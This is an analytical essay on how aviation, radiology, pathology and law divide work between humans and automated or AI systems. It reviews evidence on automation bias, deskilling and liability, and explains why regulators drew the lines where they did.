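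It would also create a new risk, which pilots raised in Munich. Suppose a flight is legal only because each pilot is due to sleep for two hours. If the first officer wakes the captain after 30 minutes, the flight may be unable to reach its destination within the legal working day. The first officer would have a strong reason to deal with a problem alone instead of waking the captain.

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign led by ALPA and the international pilots' federation. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* presents this as the first time workers from across aviation have united on the issue. The ITF was acting on a resolution that unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers adopted in 2024. Sara Nelson, who heads an American flight attendants' union, said "one pilot means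 no backup".

ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, also describes smaller crews as the start of job cuts across the industry: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." Cabin crew and ground staff have reason to worry about that, but the argument concerns employment and would apply even if a lone pilot were perfectly safe. Unlike EASA's position, the unions' demand for at least two pilots on every flight deck includes no test that new technology could pass.

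### EASA turns to the "smart cockpit"

In January 2025, before the study appeared, EASA postponed its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, it made any new rules on eMCO part of its work on the "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

A smart cockpit would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and health, and help protect the flight deck from intruders. Airlines would first use it with two pilots on duty. It would have to improve safety there before EASA considered whether one pilot could manage with it. Airlines could thus gather evidence without exposing passengers to the risk of a lone pilot. The unions have little reason to oppose this, since they say they welcome automation that supports a two-pilot crew.

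It leaves one problem unsolved. Flights with two pilots cannot show how a tired pilot behaves after two hours alone, or how well a colleague takes over after being woken. They can show how often a drowsiness camera fails, because the other pilot will usually notice the cases it misses, but only if somebody records what that pilot noticed.

As of early December 2026, EASA had not approved eMCO and no airline was flying large passenger jets this way. EASA expected to publish a fully revised European safety plan around the end of the year that would apply from 2027.

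In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets that normally need two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft. The FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). Permission for eMCO would also come with conditions, one of which the Munich captains broke within minutes.

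### When pilots must obey the machine

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. If they fail, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large airliners tells pilots to climb or descend as a last defence. It works in four steps.

1. The unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby about once a second, and calculates how fast they are approaching.
2. If another aircraft could come dangerously close within roughly 20 to 48 seconds, a voice warns the crew of traffic.
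3. If the danger continues, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, the voice gives an instruction such as "climb". The two aircraft's units exchange signals so that one crew climbs and the other descends.
4. The pilot starts the manoeuvre within about five seconds and tells the controller, who stops giving that aircraft instructions until the danger has passed.

For years the rules did not say clearly enough what pilots should do if a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were injured. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two screens, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later the Russian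 crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators blamed both the late instruction from air traffic control and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending against TCAS. They also found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian aircraft's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS. In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Pilots may refuse a TCAS instruction only if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into the ground.

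TCAS should take priority here because it has better information. A controller's radar picture may be several seconds old and does not show what TCAS is about to instruct. TCAS also works only if both crews comply. If one pilot follows personal judgement instead, a correct instruction to the other aircraft may become fatal. Requiring a human to check each instruction would therefore make the system less safe.

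In 2009 regulators certified an Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre. Zon and Roelen assumed that every eMCO aircraft would have such a function and that the lone pilot would monitor it. They worried that the sudden movement might startle a pilot who had no colleague to help make sense of it.

### Emergency autoland

Airliners have been able to land automatically in fog since the 1960s, while pilots set up and monitor the landing. Emergency autoland systems are for when nobody on board can fly. The FAA first certified one, made by the electronics company Garmin, in May 2020 for a small propeller aircraft. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length. It also announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops the engine.

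Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system took over and landed the plane at an airport near Denver. It automatically radioed that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They chose to leave the system on because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

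The landing showed that the system can work in difficult conditions. It also showed that capable pilots may hand over the whole flight so they can deal with another problem, which was not the designers' main purpose for the system. The pilots could have switched the system off at any time, but according to the operator they could not take over some of its tasks and leave it the rest.

Airbus has tested automatic diversion and landing for airliners in a project called DragonFly. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that such projects may remain at the research stage for lack of regulatory support. A reliable version would help with one of the main objections to eMCO, since the aircraft could divert and land itself if the lone pilot collapsed, but it would not prevent a conscious pilot from choosing the wrong airport.

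### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave another system authority to move an aircraft's controls, and that system contributed to two crashes. The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down in those conditions.

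MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. It also persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, which helped airlines avoid costly simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with American prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

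In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. According to press reports, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped them find the switches that stopped the tail from moving.

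After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX tried this. They could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying, turned the motor on again, and crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Disclosure was therefore not enough. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, but a failed sensor also set off several other alarms at once.

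The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the controls. Airlines must also train pilots on it.

### What pilots accept from a machine

| | TCAS | Emergency autoland | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a machine acts | Seconds remain and the crews must coordinate | Nobody may be able to fly | To make the aircraft handle as the rules required |
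| Task | Climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | Reach a suitable airport and land | Push the nose down |
| What the crew knows | A voice gives the order, and crews practise the response | Screens and voice messages explain what is happening | Nothing, before the first crash |
| If the system is wrong | The pilot can refuse an unsafe manoeuvre | A pilot can switch it off | It could act repeatedly, and was hard to stop without knowing the cause |

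The accepted systems act where people have little or no chance of doing better. A pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision cannot work out what the other crew will do, and a passenger cannot land a plane. eMCO lacks this justification because a second pilot is available, but the airline would prefer that pilot to rest.

MCAS also had a narrow task, so a narrow task alone does not make a system safe. Its designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor, and the pilots who would have to respond did not know MCAS existed. Engineers have spent decades studying how TCAS fails. After Überlingen, they improved its ability to reverse an instruction when one crew does the opposite, and they replaced a confusing spoken order with "level off". They could make these corrections because investigators had recordings of what the system did and pilots knew what it was supposed to do.

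This history makes it harder to accept the manufacturers' silence about their eMCO systems. If a device is to determine whether a lone pilot is fit to fly, its manufacturer would need to tell regulators how often it fails, and tell pilots what its limits are, before anyone slept while relying on it.

TCAS, autoland and MCAS all follow rules that engineers wrote, which helps them list possible failures and test for each. This is harder to do with software that learns from data. The Munich pilots asked for a tool that would suggest diversion airports by weighing the weather, the runway and any damage to the aircraft. Such a tool could use AI and still leave the decision to the crew. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA is writing rules for AI across aviation and that developers showed it cockpit decision-support systems in September 2026.

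## Does the required human check work?

Doctors who sign AI-drafted reports, lawyers who verify AI-written briefs and pilots who watch an autopilot are all supposed to catch the machine's errors. Experiments, mostly in medical imaging, show that reviewers catch some of these errors, but they often make more mistakes when the machine shows them a wrong answer than when they work alone. A doctor with AI can still outperform a doctor without it, because good software is right much more often than it is wrong.

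### Three ways a reviewer can fail

Automation bias causes harm when the machine is running but wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, becomes visible when the machine is switched off. Vigilance decline is the falling chance that a person will notice a rare event during a long watch, and it can affect people who distrust the machine and have kept their skills. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

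The remedies differ too. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has decided should reduce automation bias, regular practice without the machine should preserve skill, and shorter shifts should help reviewers stay alert.

Experts also miss things for reasons unrelated to machines or long shifts. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it because they were concentrating on finding nodules. A fair test of a human check therefore compares its results with what the same people achieve unaided, rather than with a perfect score.

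### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose an AI and a human both examine every case, and a flag from either is enough to send the patient for more tests. The disease goes undetected only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = AI's miss rate × chance that the human also misses what the AI missed

If an AI misses 10 per cent of cases, a human reviewer misses 20 per cent and their errors are independent, both will miss the disease in 20 of every 1,000 patients who have it. If the reviewer instead accepts 70 per cent of the AI's misses, that number rises to 70. The AI alone would miss 100, so the review still helps, but it catches 30 of the AI's misses instead of 80.

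Better software can lead to more missed cases if reviewers trust it too much. If the AI's miss rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers come to accept 70 per cent of its misses instead of 20, the share of cases missed by both rises from 2 to 3.5 per cent. The AI and the reviewer can also miss the same case without any automation bias, because a faint tumour, for example, is hard for both to detect.

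In most workplaces the human makes the final decision, so cases can also be missed when the human dismisses a correct flag. Suppose the reviewer in the 7 per cent example also dismisses 5 per cent of the AI's correct flags. The AI flags 90 per cent of the diseased patients, so this adds 4.5 points and brings the total missed to 11.5 per cent. That is better than the human alone, who misses 20 per cent, but worse than the AI alone, which misses 10 per cent. In MAVARIC, the British trial of smear reading, most of the missed cases were ones that the machine had correctly flagged and the human had dismissed.

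Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

### When the AI is wrong

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The suggested grade was correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

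The "AI" was a simulation. The comparison was between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how many mammograms the radiologists would have graded correctly with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again with the software six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29 per cent unaided to 61 per cent with the software. At those rates, if the software misses 10 per cent of cancers, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 2.9 per cent when the reader works without seeing its output and 6.1 per cent when the reader sees it first.

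Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' eyes settled on the missed cancers slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

The same readers coped better with the software's false alarms. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, with three marks given suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman before they saw the marks, and only two did afterwards. The low scores may have reassured them, but when the software misses a cancer, readers have no mark or score to question.

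These experiments contained far more disease and AI errors than ordinary screening does. In the English study, the software was wrong about nearly half of the 60 cases, and two thirds of the cases were cancers. Readers who meet that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the effect could be larger in practice. But the researchers also chose difficult cases, which could exaggerate the effect, so its size is less certain than its direction.

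Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, though how much depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

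### When the machine writes in sentences

Lawyers and a growing number of doctors check text from language models. The court cases over invented citations don't show how often lawyers miss errors, and the closest experiment involved doctors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is plausible that fluent, confident writing makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this.

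*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group, but the researchers inserted serious mistakes into those for the other. About 70 per cent of each group consulted it, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

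The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but its age hardly matters because the researchers planted the errors. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect doctors from being misled by them. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

### When the AI helps

A reviewer can gain more from the machine's correct answers than they lose from its mistakes. The table below applies the English readers' figures to an imaginary group of 1,000 women with cancer. The percentages in the first row are assumptions.

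| Illustration: 1,000 cancers | Reader alone finds | Reader with AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI marks | 720 (80 per cent) | 828 (92 per cent) |
| 100 that the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| Total | 791 | 867 |

With AI, the reader finds 76 more cancers overall but misses 32 more of the cancers the AI did not mark. A hospital that looks only at the total will see a success and overlook the women whose cancers the reader would have found without the software.

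Other experiments have found such gains or come close. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Sensitivity was 87.2 per cent with AI and 81.7 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance, and reading times were similar. The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence that radiologists and AI can do better together, though its software also determined how many radiologists read each image.

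An accurate AI does not necessarily make the professional using it more accurate. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Alongside an X-ray, they saw the AI's estimated probability that a condition was present, the patient's medical history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve and they took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI was not given, did make them more accurate.

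The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, a mistake called automation neglect. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although both estimates were based on the same X-ray.

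Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a hazy patch estimates a 40 per cent chance that this patient has it. The AI also estimates 40 per cent, based on the same patch. If the AI's estimate adds no new information, the radiologist should stay at 40 per cent. Treating the two estimates as independent and giving both full weight would raise the figure to 80 per cent. With the lower weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would arrive at about 53 per cent, which is still too high. The low weight on the AI's estimate also does harm when the AI correctly finds nothing wrong, because the radiologist keeps worrying about a healthy patient.

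Automation neglect and automation bias can occur together. A radiologist may give the software's good advice too little weight on average and still overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI model they used was published in 2019. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but radiologists would still need to learn how to combine its output with their own judgement.

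### Does the skill survive?

A reviewer who has lost the ability to do the job unaided cannot provide an independent check. The American College of Radiology requires users to be able to read an image without AI. This safeguard works only if they keep that ability after years of reading with AI.

The most cited evidence against that assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. For *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share that found at least one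 adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but something else may have changed between the two periods. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination was almost the same. The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what adenomas look like.

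A Norwegian trial supports that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
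| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their habits may have been stronger and might fade once the software was removed. The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss, partly because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. It also found no sign that they learned anything lasting from the software.

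In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This is worrying for any system that relies on people to supervise a machine, because knowing what is happening matters more to a supervisor than being able to work the controls.

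### Giving humans and AI separate roles

If people are this bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's, one option is to have one or the other decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues used the behaviour of radiologists in their experiment to calculate how a hospital should assign chest X-rays. They found that the AI should decide many of the cases where its confidence is high, and that a radiologist should decide most of the others without seeing its estimate. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, only about half of the cases would go to a human.

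One of their co-authors, the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar proposal in July 2025 with Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

- *AI first*: the software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
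- *Doctor first*: the radiologist interprets the image, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the software handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could have AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the doctor go first when teaching. Rajpurkar argued that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." He told Radiology Today that case allocation was the most promising model. Case allocation includes autonomous triage, which Vara's September certificate permits for breast screening.

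Case allocation removes automation bias from the cases the AI handles alone, but only because no human reviews them. In the formula, the chance that the human misses what the AI missed becomes 100 per cent. If reviewers were already accepting 70 per cent of the AI's misses, the joint miss rate would rise from 7 to 10 per cent. A hospital can justify this only if the AI's miss rate is very low in the cases it handles alone, or if radiologists use the time they save to find more disease elsewhere. When allocation depends on the AI's confidence, no radiologist would review the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong.

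The other models also have weaknesses. An AI that summarises a patient's records can leave out a fact that would have changed the diagnosis, so a radiologist who relies on the summary is still exposed to automation bias. Radiologists who see only difficult images may tire sooner, and trainees may not see enough normal images to learn what normal looks like. Agarwal and colleagues analysed one condition at a time, but a real X-ray can show several.

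*Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, although it accepts that AI can lead a skilled doctor to abandon a correct judgement. This supports designing the teamwork better, but it does not show that a given hospital's teamwork is safer than allocation. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves asked for pilot programmes with openly shared results, and for independent bodies to certify AI for clinical use. Topol said it was too early for a definitive assessment. Their proposal is strongest for tasks such as screening, where researchers can count what the software missed, and weakest for tasks where nobody learns the right answer.

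### Making reviewers look for themselves

Reviewers can guard against anchoring on the AI's answer by making their own decision before they see it. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection available. He also wants radiologists to record every disagreement with the software, so that their department learns where the software fails.

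In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time would improve accuracy by about 11.6 points. Deciding first reduces the danger of being misled by the AI but doesn't remove it, since students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

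The human and the AI can also work separately, with another person settling their disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past examinations of 50,000 women from two British centres, with 22 readers settling 8,732 cases. When AI replaced the second human reader, sensitivity and specificity were no more than 5 per cent worse than with two humans, the margin the researchers had set. The first reader still gave an independent opinion, as the formula's best case requires.

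Reading first takes time, so employers may resist it. A hurried doctor can also click "normal" just to reveal the AI's answer, unless the software records the first opinion and someone compares it with the final one. Some new services reverse the order. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a primary care programme at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, in which an AI agent takes the patient's history and suggests diagnoses and treatments before the doctor is involved. The doctor can no longer form a first impression without the AI's influence.

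Explanations may help radiologists catch the software's errors, but the evidence is limited. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. They showed automation bias in 36.1 per cent of the cases with deliberately wrong advice, and in about 17 per cent when the software also highlighted the areas behind its answer. Pesapane warns that such highlighting shows which areas the software relied on but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

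Planted test cases would show whether reviewers are still checking. Airports already do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could insert old mammograms with cancers that the software missed, shown with its original "normal" rating. Ordinary work provides too few missed cancers to test this, because in PRAIM, radiologists found only about one cancer in every 5,800 examinations that the software rated normal. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year, 57 per cent of them rated normal, would find one about every two years.

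Suppose the hospital plants 25 such cancers a year and the radiologist catches 15. The catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 39 to 79 per cent. Pooling the results of ten radiologists who each caught 15 of 25 would narrow the range to roughly 54 to 66 per cent. That is precise enough to use in the formula and to tell whether signing each case protects patients. The hospital would have to keep planted results from reaching real patients. A law firm could run the same test with false citations, provided it removed them before filing.

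Workload limits protect the time that checking requires. American cytotechnologists may screen only a set number of smears a day, but no comparable limit applies to a lawyer checking AI drafts. AI can also make each case take longer to read. In the English eye-tracking study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on the screen to 34 seconds with four or more. An employer who raised the daily quota because readers now had AI would leave them less time for each case, even though they might need more.

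### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person who oversees an automated system but has little control over it can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although because of automation they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency.

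The description fits some of the checks professions now require. A radiologist may sign hundreds of AI drafts a day, and a lawyer may receive a brief minutes before the deadline. Signing moves the legal risk to that person whether or not they could properly check the work. This arrangement benefits vendors, who can sell the product as an assistant, and the profession, which is still paid for the signature.

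Defenders of the required check usually reply that accountability is valuable even when the reviewer catches few errors. A patient harmed by a missed cancer needs someone who must explain what happened and who has insurance or an employer that can pay. A reviewer whose licence is at stake also has a reason to refuse a bad tool or demand more time. A company's terms of use do not give the patient any of these protections.

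The reply is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not pretend to have checked every case. The head of a screening unit could answer for the choice of software, its threshold and its measured miss rate. Being responsible for a decision also does not guarantee that a person will judge independently. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified some breast images correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4 per cent of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

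It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. But if a hospital gives its radiologists 15 seconds to check each AI draft, it has decided how carefully they can check, and it should answer for the errors that a longer look would have caught.

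## Why the lines fell where they did

The table places nine settlements from the four professions on the four-step scale: AI advises (1), drafts for a human's signature (2), decides a defined subset alone (3) or decides every case under monitoring (4).

| Settlement | Step | Who set the line | Instrument | Burden of proof | If the machine fails | Who is liable | Direction by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
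| American radiology | 1 | FDA | Device clearance | Company | A radiologist reads every image anyway | Radiologist and employer | Towards drafted reports |
| European radiology | 3 on sale; 1 in German breast screening | Notified bodies; German screening authorities | CE certificate; screening rules | Company | Radiologists resume reading | Unsettled for unread images | More products certified, German rules unchanged |
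| American Pap smears | 3 | FDA | Device approval | Company | A later smear may catch the miss | Laboratory | Shrinking as HPV testing spreads |
| Tissue pathology | 1 | FDA and laboratory directors | Device authorisation; laboratory rules | Company, then each laboratory | The pathologist examines the slide | Pathologist and laboratory | More assistance, no autonomous diagnosis |
| Lawyers' own use of AI | 2 | Courts, bars, California's legislature | Ethics rules, sanctions, statute | Nobody before use | A judge or opponent may notice | Lawyer | More explicit duties to check |
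| Legal help without a lawyer | 4, often without the monitoring | Companies, by launching first | UPL rules and exemptions | Whoever objects | Usually nothing | Disputed in court | States diverging |
| European airliners in cruise | 2, with two pilots | EU and EASA | Crew rules | Manufacturer | Two pilots take over | Airline, or maker for a design fault | Decision on solo flying postponed to 2030 |
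| Collision avoidance | 3 | ICAO | Operating procedures | Pilot who refuses an instruction | The pilot may refuse an unsafe manoeuvre | Depends on the cause | Towards autopilots that fly the manoeuvre |
| Emergency autoland | 3 | FAA | Certification | Manufacturer | A pilot, if able, switches it off | Depends on the cause | First real emergency in December 2025 |

The steps fit aviation only loosely, because pilots supervise an autopilot continuously instead of signing its output. The liability column shows where liability usually falls, though the facts of a case can change that.

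### Five explanations

No single explanation fits every row, but control over the legal permission needed to put a machine into use comes closest.

Stronger evidence of safety explains greater freedom for machines in only some of these cases. It does for Pap smears, where AutoPap was given a larger role only after its maker returned with more data. It also explains the limits on solo flying in cruise, because nobody could show equivalent safety. It does not explain legal help at all, since chatbots that advise tenants have more freedom than any other system in the table and their makers had to prove the least. German breast screening also fits poorly. German rules require two radiologists even where the Swedish MASAI trial supports using one, while Vara's certificate allows reading without any radiologist on weaker evidence.

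Professional self-interest predicts what professional bodies ask for better than it predicts what they get. The American College of Radiology's draft bill and the pilots' campaign would both keep their members involved in every case, while radiologists were glad to let AI handle the incidental findings that earned them little. But the American pilots' union fought to keep the flight engineer and lost. Lawyers write many of their own rules, yet they have lost more work to unsupervised machines than doctors or pilots have. The American Bar Association's advice on hourly fees even goes against lawyers' financial interests.

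The widest gap in the table is explained by whether the law requires approval before a product can be used. A company cannot sell a diagnostic device or an airliner until a regulator approves it, so existing practice continues during the debate. A chatbot needs no approval to answer a question about a lease, so people keep using it while lawyers argue. Rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) are enforced only when somebody complains or sues, and lawyers complain more often than consumers do. Some products face further legal limits after approval. Vara won its certificate and then faced Germany's screening rules. Requiring approval also does not determine what a regulator will allow. The FDA let a machine close Pap smears without human review in 1998 but has not publicly done the same for any radiology image.

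A shortage of practitioners creates demand for a machine, but often doesn't lead to permission for it to work alone. American patients wait much longer for imaging results than they used to, yet a physician still reads every image. British cytology laboratories cannot fill their posts, yet their professional body wants AI under human control. Shortage better explains the use of AI for legal help, because many people who consult a chatbot could not afford a lawyer. It best explains autoland, which is meant to land an aircraft when no pilot is able to.

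The last explanation is that people accept autonomy when errors show up soon and somebody can count them. Missed smears are common enough to count in a trial, but fatal airline accidents are too rare. TCAS leaves recordings for investigators. California's new law also fits, since its strictest duty to check covers citations, which anyone can look up. Legal chatbots are again the exception. Their errors can stay hidden for years, but their makers never had to count them because the chatbots didn't need approval. Countable errors matter mainly because they give whoever approves a system evidence to judge it by.

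### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. It tracked breathing, blood oxygen and responsiveness, and cut the dose if they worsened. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a 2007 randomised trial of 1,000 patients that compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives, midazolam and an opioid. Nurses working under a gastroenterologist gave the sedation in both groups. During colonoscopy, blood oxygen fell too low in 5 per cent of the Sedasys patients and 15 per cent of the others. An advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions in May 2009. American anaesthesiologists lobbied against the machine, and the FDA rejected it in 2010, then approved it in May 2013 only for places with an anaesthesia professional on site. Two years later four hospitals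 were using it, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015), and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016.

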